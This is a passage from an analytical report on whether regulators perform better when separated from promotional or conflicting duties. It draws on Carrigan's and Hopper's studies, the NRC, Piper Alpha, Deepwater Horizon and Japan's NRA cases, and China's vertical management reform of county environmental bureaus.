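where "multi-purpose" is 1 for a multi-purpose regulator and 0 for any other agency. The estimate of b is −9.5 points, about 20 per cent of the average multi-purpose regulator's score. Its standard error is 3.6, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. When Carrigan replaced political leaning with an indicator for each government department, which in effect compares agencies within the same department, the estimate was still −9.5, with a standard error of 4.1.

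The ratings are harder to trust as a neutral measure of performance because OMB, which was part of George W. Bush's administration, gave conservative agencies better marks. A difference in political leaning about as large as that between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior was associated with 11 extra points, more than the estimated effect of combining jobs. This would distort the comparison only if multi-purpose regulators also leaned left in ways that Carrigan's controls miss.

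The comparison group is a bigger problem for judging strictness. Of the 106 agencies that were not multi-purpose regulators, 95 did not regulate at all, so b mainly compares regulators that have other jobs with agencies that do not regulate. It is more relevant to compare multi-purpose regulators with agencies that only regulate. That gap is larger, at 15 points, but it is based on only 11 agencies that only regulate and is not adjusted for politics or funding. A high score also does not necessarily mean strict regulation, because OMB rated each programme against its goals, and a lenient regulator can meet modest goals.

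In agencies that combined regulation with other work, regulatory programmes scored about the same as the other programmes (49.0 and 48.2). This suggests that combining jobs made the agencies worse at everything, rather than that the other job crowded out regulation. In federal staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29 per cent of employees in multi-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities, against 32 per cent in agencies that only regulated. Differences in these answers accounted for some of the performance gap between the two kinds of agency, but combining jobs still predicted a lower score after Carrigan controlled for them.

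Carrigan also tested whether combining any two kinds of programme had the same effect. Of six other kinds, only services delivered directly by federal employees showed a clear penalty when an agency combined them with something else (−11.0 points, standard error 3.9). He concludes that regulators have particular difficulty with other jobs. The evidence for that is thin, because the estimates for loans (−7.7) and block grants (−7.1) were also negative and fairly close to the −9.5 for regulators, but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

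*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) better explains which combinations of mandates cause problems. Federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same target. These conflicts left staff unsure of the agency's priorities, which helped explain the poor results. In one of Carrigan's examples, the Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, began evaluating disability claims in the late 1970s, and its staff came into conflict with clients who had once supported them.

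By this account, a mine inspectorate that must also attract mining investment faces a conflict, because it has to help and restrain the same companies. An inspectorate that also checks the safety of bridges has two jobs but no such conflict. The 2018 finding is therefore about dual mandates that conflict in this way, and gives much less reason to worry about agencies that are merely large or have varied duties.

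Neither of Carrigan's studies shows what happens when a government splits up an agency. OMB did not regrade every programme each year, so he could not follow the same agencies before and after a reform. If Congress had already broken up the worst combined agencies, his estimate would understate the harm of combining jobs. But Congress may have given several jobs to agencies whose work was already difficult, in which case the estimate would overstate that harm.

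### State agencies and the air pollution results

Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, recounts that observers in the late 1960s and early 1970s worried about "superdepartments", state agencies that combined pollution control with natural-resource management. They contrasted these with "mini-EPAs", which concentrated on pollution, like the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1975 the head of one state agency rejected the criticism, saying that a reorganisation's success depended on the history of the programmes, the timing and the leadership.

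The strongest evidence for mini-EPAs comes from air pollution. In *The Regulation of Combination*, Hopper (2017) used staff interviews and enforcement data from 2010 to 2014 to study the 15 states whose environmental agencies also manage natural resources. These agencies took enforcement action less often than mini-EPAs and imposed milder sanctions, even after she controlled for political, ideological and economic pressures. Their staff went to great lengths to get firms to comply voluntarily or through negotiation, without penalties that might hurt the firms financially.

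In her doctoral dissertation, Hopper (2016) also included states that combine pollution control with public health, which brought the number of combined agencies to 20. She found that these agencies classed fewer violations as severe and penalised violators less than independent pollution agencies did, especially where they also managed natural resources. Her explanation is that states had placed pollution programmes inside older departments that rarely punished anyone, and the programmes adopted the same approach.

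*Structuring Bureaucratic Performance?* tested the same idea on the 48 contiguous states between 1988 and 1994. It covered air, water and hazardous waste, and counted inspections and enforcement actions per facility. It also used an index of firms' pollution control spending per dollar of state output, adjusted for each state's mix of industries. Some states still spread pollution control over several boards and commissions, which gave the study one more type of agency to compare. The table shows how each type differed from a mini-EPA, after controls for politics, wealth, industry and the severity of pollution.

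| Outcome | Combined with natural resources | Combined with public health | Several boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air inspections | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |
| Air enforcement | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Water inspections | No clear difference (lower, p = 0.12) | No clear difference | Lower |
| Water enforcement | No clear difference | Lower | Lower |
| Hazardous-waste inspections | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |
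| Hazardous-waste enforcement | No clear difference | Higher | No clear difference |
| Firms' spending on pollution control | No clear difference | Higher | Lower |

The air enforcement results agree with Hopper's, which cover a period about twenty years earlier. Outside air pollution, the results give the theory little support. Of the fourteen comparisons between mini-EPAs and the two kinds of combined agency, three show weaker regulation in the combined agency, four show stronger regulation, and seven show no clear difference. The most consistent pattern in the data is that states with several boards did worse than states with mini-EPAs on five of the seven outcomes. However, only five states had several boards in 1988, and none did by 1994.

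### Why the studies differ

Hopper studied only air pollution, and the two bodies of work agree on air enforcement. They differ on whether her result applies to pollution control in general. The hazardous-waste results suggest that it does not, perhaps partly because the hazard is different. A health department has its own reasons to care about toxic waste near people's homes, so its two jobs may reinforce each other in this area. This is a guess, but it fits the higher inspection and enforcement rates in health agencies. It is a weaker explanation for why natural-resources agencies also inspected waste sites more often.

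The studies also use different measures. The 2024 study counted every enforcement action equally, whatever the size of the penalty. Hopper also looked at the severity of punishment and found combined agencies milder on that too. An agency that issued many small penalties would look strict in the 2024 data but lenient in Hopper's.

Both studies mostly compare states with one another. Hardly any state changed its agency's structure during the years Hopper studied. Nine did between 1988 and 1994, but these were too few for the other study to rely on comparing each state with its own past. If states that dislike strict regulation also tend to put pollution control in a natural-resources department, some of the apparent effect of structure comes from that dislike. The controls for ideology and industry reduce this problem but don't remove it.

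Szymanski's history shows how a state's past can shape its enforcement. New Jersey created a statewide air pollution programme in 1954 and could design it almost from scratch. Ohio had pioneered city smoke control decades earlier, and its city agencies remained the centre of pollution control through the 1960s. Ohio did not set up a state air pollution board until 1967, and it placed the board above the city agencies, which kept many of their old practices. New Jersey's programme has traditionally ranked higher than Ohio's. A statistical comparison based only on the type of agency in each state would miss this difference in origins.

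Other research on the states is just as divided. Szymanski reports that Bedwell (2016), in *Applying a Positive Theory of Organizations*, found that agency structure did not affect whether states adopted more extensive environmental policies, while a 2023 study by JoyAnna Miller found mini-EPAs generally more effective at controlling air pollution. Both findings can be true, because a state can pass the same laws as its neighbour but enforce them less.

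### Milder punishment or fewer violations

For air pollution, the lower enforcement rates in combined agencies probably reflect tolerance of violations more than better compliance. Between 1988 and 1994, combined agencies inspected air polluters about as often as mini-EPAs did but took fewer enforcement actions, so they either found fewer violations or punished fewer of those they found. Hopper's interviews suggest a reluctance to punish. She also found that combined agencies class fewer violations as severe, which may be one way they avoid punishing polluters, since an inspector who records a leak as minor has no need to propose a fine.

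Reluctance to punish does not prove that firms pollute more. The officials Hopper interviewed were trying to get compliance by negotiation, and if they succeed, a combined agency could impose fewer penalties and have equally clean plants. They could also be failing, with firms expecting more negotiation instead of a penalty. Enforcement records alone can't show which is true, and nobody independently checked whether the plants met their limits.

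Such records are hard to interpret. Oddly, the 2024 study found lower inspection and enforcement rates in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group. Firms in those states may have been cleaner and needed less attention, or the membership figures may reflect something else. Firms under some combined agencies may also be cleaner.

Firms' spending on pollution control, the closest measure of their behaviour in either study, was higher in states with health agencies than in states with mini-EPAs. Spending is a rough guide to compliance because firms can switch off the equipment they buy, and the figure also reflects federal action and the strictness of the rules. The 2024 study lists the effect of agency design on pollution levels as a question researchers have yet to address.

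Neither study follows a group of plants to see whether they kept meeting a standard. Hopper's data cover five years and the later study's cover seven, but both describe only what agencies did in those years. Their agreement on air pollution suggests that a difference in enforcement can last for decades, but it does not establish that firms under mini-EPAs complied for longer.

### The version of the claim that survives

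The claim that single-purpose agencies regulate more strictly is wrong, or at least far too broad. Health agencies were stricter than mini-EPAs on hazardous waste, and natural-resources agencies were no different on most outcomes in the 2024 study.

The narrower claim that an agency tends to perform worse, and is likely to punish firms less, when it must both help and restrain them is better supported. Carrigan's 2018 article supports the claim about performance for federal agencies. Hopper's work supports the claim about punishment for air pollution, where she found the most lenient enforcement in agencies that also managed natural resources, the state agencies most likely to have a stake in the industries they regulate. The water results count against the claim about punishment, because health agencies enforced less than mini-EPAs there, but natural-resources agencies did not.

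If the narrower claim is right, reformers should worry most about an inspectorate's duty to promote the industry it inspects. They have much less reason to take away its other safety work, and doing so could deprive it of information it needs. Merging scattered boards into one agency may improve enforcement as much as giving that agency a single purpose, although the evidence comes from only a handful of states.

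## Nuclear and offshore oil regulators after separation from energy promotion

The United States, Britain and Japan have taken safety regulation away from officials whose job was to promote nuclear power or offshore oil, and the United States has done so twice. Three of these four separations followed a disaster. Each has a record of more than a decade, though the regulators counted different things and kept different parts of the old arrangement.

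### The US Atomic Energy Commission, 1974

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. Carrigan recounts, in the book based on his dissertation, that critics through the 1960s and early 1970s alleged that its safety programme was too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. In 1974 Congress gave the promotional work to an Energy Research and Development Administration and the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The old commission's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and brought their rules and habits with them. The NRC's members serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause, a protection the White House has been testing since 2025.

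The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. Four years later, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. The Kemeny commission's October 1979 report to the president found that the old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated. The NRC then tightened its requirements on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and the industry founded a private body to inspect and rate its plants. Serious events and emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. This improvement followed the accident rather than the separation from energy promotion, and both the NRC and the industry body pushed for it.

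The NRC has no duty to promote nuclear power, yet nearly three decades after it issued a fire protection rule in 1980, it had still not settled what compliance required. The rule, which covers the cables that control plants' safety systems, followed a March 1975 fire that damaged such cables at the Browns Ferry plant. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that plants were still relying for long periods on stopgaps, such as employees who patrol for fires, instead of making permanent repairs.

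The NRC could also be lenient without a ministry telling it to be. In autumn 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the company the cost of stopping early.

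### British offshore safety after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The Department of Energy, which regulated offshore safety, also licensed oilfields and wanted them to produce. One of its inspectors had visited the platform that June and found little wrong. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, judged the department's inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe, and found that a long-running shortage of inspectors had made them less frequent and less thorough.

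In April 1991 the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, and left licensing with the energy department. Cullen had preferred the HSE even to a better-staffed Department of Energy, mainly because the HSE already regulated in the way he wanted. He wanted each operator to write a *safety case*, a document that identifies the hazards of one installation and shows how the operator controls them. Regulations made in 1992 required existing installations to have a safety case accepted by the HSE by November 1995. Britain thus changed the regulator, its staffing and the standard within about five years.

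Leaks are a sensible thing to count because a gas leak started the Piper Alpha disaster. Operators have reported theirs to an HSE database since 1992. The more serious leaks roughly halved between 1999–2000 and the mid-2000s, then rose from 61 in 2008–09 to 85 in 2009–10. Because companies report the leaks themselves, some of the movement may come from changes in reporting.

Better evidence on durable compliance comes from an inspection campaign that the HSE ran from 2004 to 2007, about a decade after the safety-case deadline. Its inspectors visited nearly 100 installations to check whether operators were maintaining the equipment that prevents or contains a major accident. They found widespread neglect, including long maintenance backlogs. A follow-up in 2009 reported considerable improvement. Operators had written the documents and installed the hardware, but neglected maintenance until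 the regulator inspected it specifically.

### The Minerals Management Service after Deepwater Horizon

The US Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, regulate their drilling and collect the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil over three months, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). A month after the explosion, the department announced plans to break up the MMS. It opened a separate revenue office in October 2010. A year later it divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

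This separation was much weaker than the British one. Both bureaus stayed inside the Interior Department and reported to the same assistant secretary, who was responsible for both mineral development and safety. The presidential commission on the spill had recommended more insulation, including a fixed term for the head of the safety agency. The department did extend the split in 2023 by moving responsibility for the safety of offshore wind farms from the leasing bureau to BSEE (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

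The safety regulator gained staff. BSEE's *Performance Data Table 2024* (2025) gives total inspections and inspections per inspector for each year from 2010 to 2024. Dividing the first by the second gives 77 inspectors in 2010, about 147 in 2017 and 126 in 2024. Inspections rose far less, from 10,141 in 2010 to 11,249 in 2024, so each inspector did fewer inspections and may have spent longer on each. The table below groups the same data into five-year periods.

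| | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors (yearly average) | 112 | 139 | 131 |
| Inspections (yearly average) | 10,126 | 9,808 | 11,382 |
| Production violations per 1,000 components inspected | 41 | 24 | 12 |
| Violations in well operations (total) | 1,235 | 882 | 410 |
| Losses of well control (total) | 22 | 7 | 15 |

The large fall in production violations began only after 2014. Inspectors recorded 46 per 1,000 components in 2010 and 44 in 2014, three years after the split, and the rate then dropped every year until 2018. Operators may have complied more, or inspectors may have written up less of what they saw. Companies also removed many old platforms during these years. A few bad operators can also affect the total. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, reports that a few companies accounted for a disproportionate share of violations in 2025, while the six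 largest oil producers had excellent records.

Of the incidents in the table, losses of well control, in which oil or gas escapes the crew's control, are the most like a small Deepwater Horizon. They show no steady trend, and the counts are low enough for one bad year to change the overall pattern. BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics* lists no losses of well control and no deaths in its latest year, apparently 2025. It also lists 182 fires, compared with 71 in the bureau's performance data for 2017, though the two sources may not count fires in the same way.

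In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration and left revenue collection separate. He did this by order, because the 2011 split also rested on a secretary's order, not a statute. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicated management and IT systems and keeps the safety rules adopted since 2010 in force. The offshore industry's trade association told the Associated Press that two overlapping agencies had caused inconsistencies and delays. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of the old regulator warned that the merger could harm safety oversight.

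### Did the combined duties cause the Gulf disaster?

The order also claims that reviews of the disaster blamed it mainly on failures by the companies, not on how the MMS was organised. This is a weak defence, because companies can cause a blowout that a better regulator would have prevented. A co-chairman of the presidential commission also called the MMS "certainly outgunned and possibly captured". Carrigan's case study argues more carefully against blaming the MMS's structure.

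Those who blame the conflict of interest argue that the government earns revenue only if companies produce oil, so an agency that collects the revenue has a reason not to slow production with strict inspections. Congress also let the Minerals Management Service (MMS) cover part of its budget from lease payments, which seemed to tie the regulator's own income to drilling. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sex with company staff.

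Carrigan answers that the MMS's revenue collection and offshore regulation had little to do with each other. The revenue division was based mainly in Colorado, far from the inspectors on the Gulf coast, and had its own systems. The offshore division did not pass on production data that auditors needed to check companies' payments. Before 2010, most of the criticism from Congress and auditors was about revenue collection, while the offshore division won awards. If the MMS had neglected safety to bring in revenue, its revenue work should have gone well.

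The budgets don't fit a joint effort to maximise revenue either. From 1983 to 1997 the offshore division's real budget fell by 38 per cent and its regulatory programme lost 24 per cent. The division's staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, while the revenue division's staff grew from 466 to 691. When the revenue division got into trouble, Congress gave it more money. Carrigan estimates that before 1997 each extra dollar for revenue collection was associated with about two dollars less for offshore work. That figure deserves little trust because it rests on 27 yearly observations of two budgets that both had long-term trends.

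The lease payments came from rent on leases that were not yet producing, so approving a well quickly would have ended the payment, contrary to what critics assumed. Congress fixed in advance the amount the agency could keep, and in 1998 the Treasury expected to receive a further $27 million from the same rent increase. After Congress let these payments support the offshore division's core work in 1997, the division's budget began to recover. The regulatory programme grew by 28 per cent over the next twelve years, though staff numbers did not grow.

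The 2008 scandal that Carrigan examines centred on a programme that took royalties in the form of oil and sold it, and the programme's staff did not inspect rigs. But a 2010 report found that inspectors in the agency's Lake Charles, Louisiana, office had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sports events. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and that some had known industry staff all their lives. This looks like capture, but it would have been just as likely in an agency that collected no revenue.

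Carrigan blames politics more than structure. Congress and the public wanted offshore oil, and the MMS gave it to them. Regulation and leasing were combined partly because the Geological Survey, which regulated offshore drilling before 1982, coordinated badly with the Bureau of Land Management, which handled leasing.

Carrigan's argument works better against the supposed conflict involving revenue collection, which most of his evidence concerns, than against the one between leasing and safety. The offshore division handled both leasing and safety, and Carrigan accepts that this allowed the MMS to favour development when politicians wanted it. He also concedes that the distance between Colorado and the Gulf is weak evidence about the top officials, who oversaw the work in both places. Critics can add that a lack of complaints about offshore safety before 2010 proves little, since hardly anyone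 outside the industry notices weak inspection until a well blows out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in its review of the book that a 1995 law gave the agency a mission to increase leasing and bring in money. The reviewer treats this as political pressure, but it also describes a dual mandate.

The two sides disagree mainly over whether a separate safety agency would have resisted the same politicians. BSEE's record suggests that one inside the Interior Department would not have resisted them for long. BSEE issued a strict well control rule in 2016, under one president, and relaxed it in 2019, under the next. This supports Carrigan's emphasis on politics, but critics would also expect it from a regulator that never left its sector ministry. Neither side's case offers much support for the 2026 merger, which reunites leasing with safety but keeps apart the two jobs that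 Carrigan found mostly harmless to combine.

### Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators. In September 2012 the government replaced the old agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA is attached to the environment ministry but does not take orders from it, and its five commissioners serve fixed terms. Energy policy stayed with METI. Most of the NRA's first staff came from the old regulators, and in 2014 it absorbed a technical support organisation, which roughly doubled its staff to about 1,000.

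The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013 for both existing and new plants. They require stronger defences against earthquakes, tsunamis and the loss of power, and a reactor can't restart until the NRA has approved it. The company has to prove its case and loses money while it waits, which gives the NRA an advantage that the offshore regulators lack. By September 2026, 15 reactors had resumed operation and 17 more were in the restart process, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Operators are decommissioning 24 of Japan's 57 commercial reactors, in some cases because the upgrades would have cost too much.

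The NRA has also made decisions that hurt large companies while the government wanted more nuclear power. In 2019 it refused to extend the deadline for building backup control facilities against terrorist attacks, so a reactor at Sendai that had already restarted was forced to stop in March 2020. From 2021 to 2023 it barred Tokyo Electric Power from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, from the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. It had earlier suspended its review of that application because the operator had rewritten geological data in it.

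A more serious case of false data came to light at Hamaoka, a coastal plant southwest of Tokyo where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, had to calculate the strongest shaking the site could experience. It told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), a committee of outside lawyers found that staff had instead picked one wave first and then selected 19 others to make it look average. The committee confirmed misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

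Chubu had begun manipulating earthquake data by about 2012, before it applied to restart any reactor. Staff felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart, and those managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* reports that the NRA's experts accepted the company's figure for maximum shaking in September 2023, nine years after the first application. The regulator learned of the fraud only in February 2025, when a whistleblower contacted it.

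The NRA then investigated and suspended the review after it confirmed the falsification and Chubu admitted it that December. NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka called the conduct "a serious challenge to safety regulation" (Associated Press, *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data*, 2026). In September 2026 Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. A month later it announced a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). By 1 December the NRA's secretariat had rated the violation at the most serious of four levels, and Japanese media expected a penalty before the end of the year, according to Zhang's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026).

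METI also punished Chubu, ordering it on 6 November to improve its operations and submit a plan to prevent a repeat (The Straits Times, *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*). The ministry kept power over the utilities after safety regulation was moved out of it, and in this case it used that power against the company.

Some critics put part of the blame on the NRA. The journalist Ishii points out in the newspaper column *原発規制報道 国民の経済的負担からの検証も必要* that the outside committee's report mentions the regulator's demands, which Chubu's staff thought unrealistic, for protection against improbably large earthquakes. He also complains that the NRA talked too little with operators. This doesn't excuse the fraud, but a strict, slow review gives companies more to gain from cheating. An insulated regulator therefore needs to be better at detecting false data than a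 lenient one, whose approval companies can get without cheating.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Neither the Gulf nor Japan has had a second disaster on the same scale, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such disasters are rare with or without reform. Suppose an industry has a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, or one every 25 years on average. The chance of 15 years without a catastrophe is then 0.96¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. If a reform halves the yearly risk, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁵, or about 74 per cent. Fifteen years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely after a reform that halves the risk as after one that does nothing. At these rates, the ratio would reach ten only after about 112 years without a catastrophe.

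Smaller incidents happen often enough to compare their rates before and after a reform, but governments tend to reform just after an unusually bad period. Because that period was partly bad luck, incident rates will probably fall over the next few years even if the reform achieves nothing.

Reforms also coincide with other changes. New federal rules on drilling safety took effect in October 2010, a year before BSEE existed. The number of inspectors rose from 77 in 2010 to 103 in 2011, and for most of 2011 they still worked for the interim agency that combined leasing with safety. Oil companies had also seen BP pay tens of billions of dollars, which gave them their own reason to be careful. After the oil price collapsed in 2014, companies drilled fewer wells, which reduced the opportunities for losses of well control. The drop in these losses from 22 to 7 may be due more to the oil price than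 to BSEE.

Incident counts are an even weaker measure of compliance in Japan. Every reactor there stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and most have stayed off since. Far less can go wrong at a reactor that isn't running, so a low count would be weak evidence that operators are complying.

*Incidents on the Outer Continental Shelf*, a US government table, includes only spills of at least 50 barrels up to 2011, but all spills of at least one barrel from 2012. This change in definition makes spills appear to jump just after the safety bureau opened.

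Difference-in-differences can't easily fix these comparisons, because each country has one nuclear regulator and one offshore safety regime, and a disaster also frightens companies and governments abroad. The split of the Atomic Energy Commission did not follow a disaster, so it avoids one of these problems. Three Mile Island came soon afterwards, but it would be wrong to blame the accident on the split.

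### What the four cases can still show

Separation is not enough to produce lasting compliance, and there are several counterexamples. Twenty-seven years after it lost any duty to promote nuclear power, the NRC delayed a shutdown to save a company money. North Sea operators neglected the upkeep of their safety equipment more than a decade after regulation had left the energy department. Even without a comparison group, these two cases show that something other than the promotional mandate contributed to the failures.

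The cases also show that an insulated regulator can keep making expensive decisions against the government's energy policy. The best evidence is the NRA's decisions between 2019 and 2026, seven or more years after its creation, when the first shock of Fukushima had faded and the government was pressing for restarts. These decisions don't prove that the NRA's legal position was the cause, because public distrust of nuclear power remained strong in Japan and the NRA might have been firm for that reason alone. Still, its record fits the credible-commitment argument better than BSEE's does, as one would expect given that the NRA is more insulated.

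The NRA and the HSE acted once they knew about a problem, but independence did less to help them find out what companies were doing. The NRA's reviewers worked on Hamaoka for nine years and needed a whistleblower to learn of the problem there. The HSE discovered the neglected equipment only when it sent inspectors to look specifically at maintenance. Both problems were hard to detect from the documents a company submits.

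The merger of the US offshore bureaus may be a better test than their separation, because no disaster preceded it and the safety rules are staying the same, at least at first. But Congress has mandated 30 new lease sales in the Gulf, so drilling may change at the same time. The Marine Minerals Administration's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) also changes how the data are presented for 2025, noting that earlier tables, which mixed operators' own reports with inspection and incident data, had confused readers. Researchers will need the underlying inspection records, broken down by operator and by the number of wells drilled, to tell whether enforcement weakens.

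## China's removal of environmental bureaus from county control

From 2016, China took more than 2,800 county environmental bureaus out of the control of county governments. The change happened on different dates in different counties, so researchers can compare counties that had made it with counties that had not. A country with a single nuclear regulator does not allow this comparison. The bureaus' conflict of interest came from the county governments, which wanted factories for the jobs and taxes but also paid the factory inspectors. The bureaus had never belonged to a ministry for industry.

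In May 2010 the government of Guzhen, a county in the eastern province of Anhui, removed six environmental officials from their posts, including the bureau's chief. They had inspected a rubber factory three times in 20 days, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Organizing regulatory structure and local air quality*. Ma, in *Minding the enforcement gap*, describes three visits in a month to a tyre manufacturer called Innova Rubber. An official of the county's disciplinary commission explained the removals by saying, "Doing that to a business really impacts on our development environment."

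Some county bureaus were also responsible for attracting investment. China Daily (2011) reported that the environmental bureau in Huaining, another county in Anhui, had to meet a compulsory quota for outside investment. The bureau brought in a factory that secretly kept running after higher authorities had ordered it to suspend production. The county government later confirmed high levels of lead in the blood of more than 100 children who lived nearby.

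### Two bosses for one bureau

A Chinese city usually governs several counties and urban districts. Before the reform, a county environmental bureau answered both to the city's environmental bureau, which gave it professional guidance, and to the county government, which controlled its money and main appointments. Chinese officials call the chain of command within a field *tiao*, or line, and the authority of a territorial government *kuai*, or piece.

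Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China's centralisation of environmental oversight* explains that the early economic reforms deliberately favoured local governments, which then competed to grow their economies. A local government could fire the head of its environmental bureau, cut the bureau's funding or freeze its staff numbers. In 2006 a smelter in Gansu province left more than 2,000 villagers with too much lead in their blood, and two chemical companies in Hunan put arsenic into a river that supplied drinking water to 80,000 people. In both places the local government had listed the polluters as "key protected enterprises". The Gansu county had also set "quiet production days" on which no inspector could enter the smelter without authorisation.

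Beijing first tried remedies that left these powers in place. In 2006, after emissions of major pollutants had risen in 17 provinces in the first half of the year, it announced that it would punish local officials who protected polluters. *Central Government To Punish Local Officials for Protecting Polluters* (2006), from the CECC, a US congressional commission, describes the plan. The national environmental agency also opened and paid for eleven regional inspection centres, but they had no authority over the local bureaus' staff or money.

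Shaanxi province had gone further in 2002, with a trial that put local bureaus under higher-level environmental authorities. County enforcement reportedly improved, but the counties resented the trial because it also moved the bureaus' budgets to those authorities.

### What the reform moved

In September 2016 the central government issued guidelines for removing environmental bureaus from county control nationwide, a reform called *vertical management*. Each county bureau became a branch of the city bureau, which now sets its tasks, funds it and appoints its officials. *Environmental vertical management reform and data manipulation in the public sector* (Xu, Li and Chen, 2024) reports that the guidelines also put the cities' pollution monitoring centres under the provinces. City governments would therefore no longer run the instruments that measured their own performance.

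City bureaus got much less protection. The provincial bureau now nominates a city bureau's director and deputies, but it has to consult the city's Communist Party committee, and the bureau is still a department of the city government. The reform therefore removed inspectors from the control of county governments, which are closest to the factories, but left them under bureaus that belong to city governments, whose leaders also want growth.

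Provinces were slow to act. In November 2018 the environment ministry told them to finish by March 2019, but some were still finalising their plans in mid-2019. By the end of that year, more than 86 per cent of the 2,846 county bureaus had become branches.

### Comparing counties that changed on different dates

Li and colleagues based their comparison on these delays. They dated each county's reform to the day its bureau hung up its new sign as a branch of the city bureau, which gave 131 different dates. Their outcome measure was the daily Air Quality Index (AQI) in 2018 and 2019 at 1,074 monitoring stations in 592 counties. The AQI combines six pollutants and rises as the air gets dirtier.

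Ordinary difference-in-differences can give wrong estimates when counties adopt a reform at different times, as they did here. If county A adopts it in January and county B in June, the method partly uses A as the comparison for B. If A's air is still getting cleaner in June, B's improvement will look too small, and may even look like a deterioration.

The remedy was a *stacked* design. For each reform date, Li and colleagues made a separate data set from the counties that changed that day and 65 counties that had still not changed by the end of 2019. They reset the calendar in each set so that the reform fell on day zero, piled the sets on top of each other and estimated an equation that, simplified, is

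log(AQI) = β × reformed + station + day + weather and season + error

where "reformed" is 1 for a county that changed and 0 for a comparison county, and β has a separate value for every fortnight before and after the reform. The station term removes permanent differences between places. The day term removes anything that hit all the counties in a data set on the same day.

Air quality in the reformed counties and the comparison group followed the same trend in the 12 weeks before the reform. The trends stayed similar for about eight weeks afterwards, and then air quality in the reformed counties improved relative to the comparison group.

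| Time since the reform | AQI relative to comparison counties |
|---|---|
| First 8 weeks | No clear change |
| 14 weeks | 8.6% lower |
| 22 weeks | 18.0% lower |
| 24 weeks | 25.1% lower |

The 14-week figure is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The slow start makes sense because the reform formally began before money and staff moved. Hunan launched its reform in July 2018 and expected to transfer the posts in August and finish the rest by the end of October. Air quality improved almost immediately where the city bureau had high revenue per resident, but took longer to improve in counties under poorer city bureaus.

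The result held up under several checks. Satellite estimates of fine particles, which local officials cannot alter, also fell after about three months. Expanding the comparison group from 65 to 256 counties by adding those that reformed later didn't change the result, and neither did dropping stations close to a county border. Company registrations showed no sign that polluting firms had moved to unreformed counties.

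### How big was the improvement?

The 25.1 per cent figure is for a single fortnight about six months after the reform. With a more conventional method, Li and colleagues found an average improvement of only 7 per cent over two years. They compare this with the 4.1 per cent average that Chen and colleagues found in a 2024 study of the weaker city-level reform. Part of the difference may arise because Chen and colleagues counted each city as reformed from the date in its province's schedule, although many cities reformed later.

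If the improvement had climbed steadily to 25 per cent between weeks 8 and 24 and then stayed there, it would have averaged about 21 per cent over two years, not 7. To average 7 per cent, it would have had to shrink to between 6 and 7 per cent for the remaining 80 weeks. Either much of the early gain faded, or the methods behind the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

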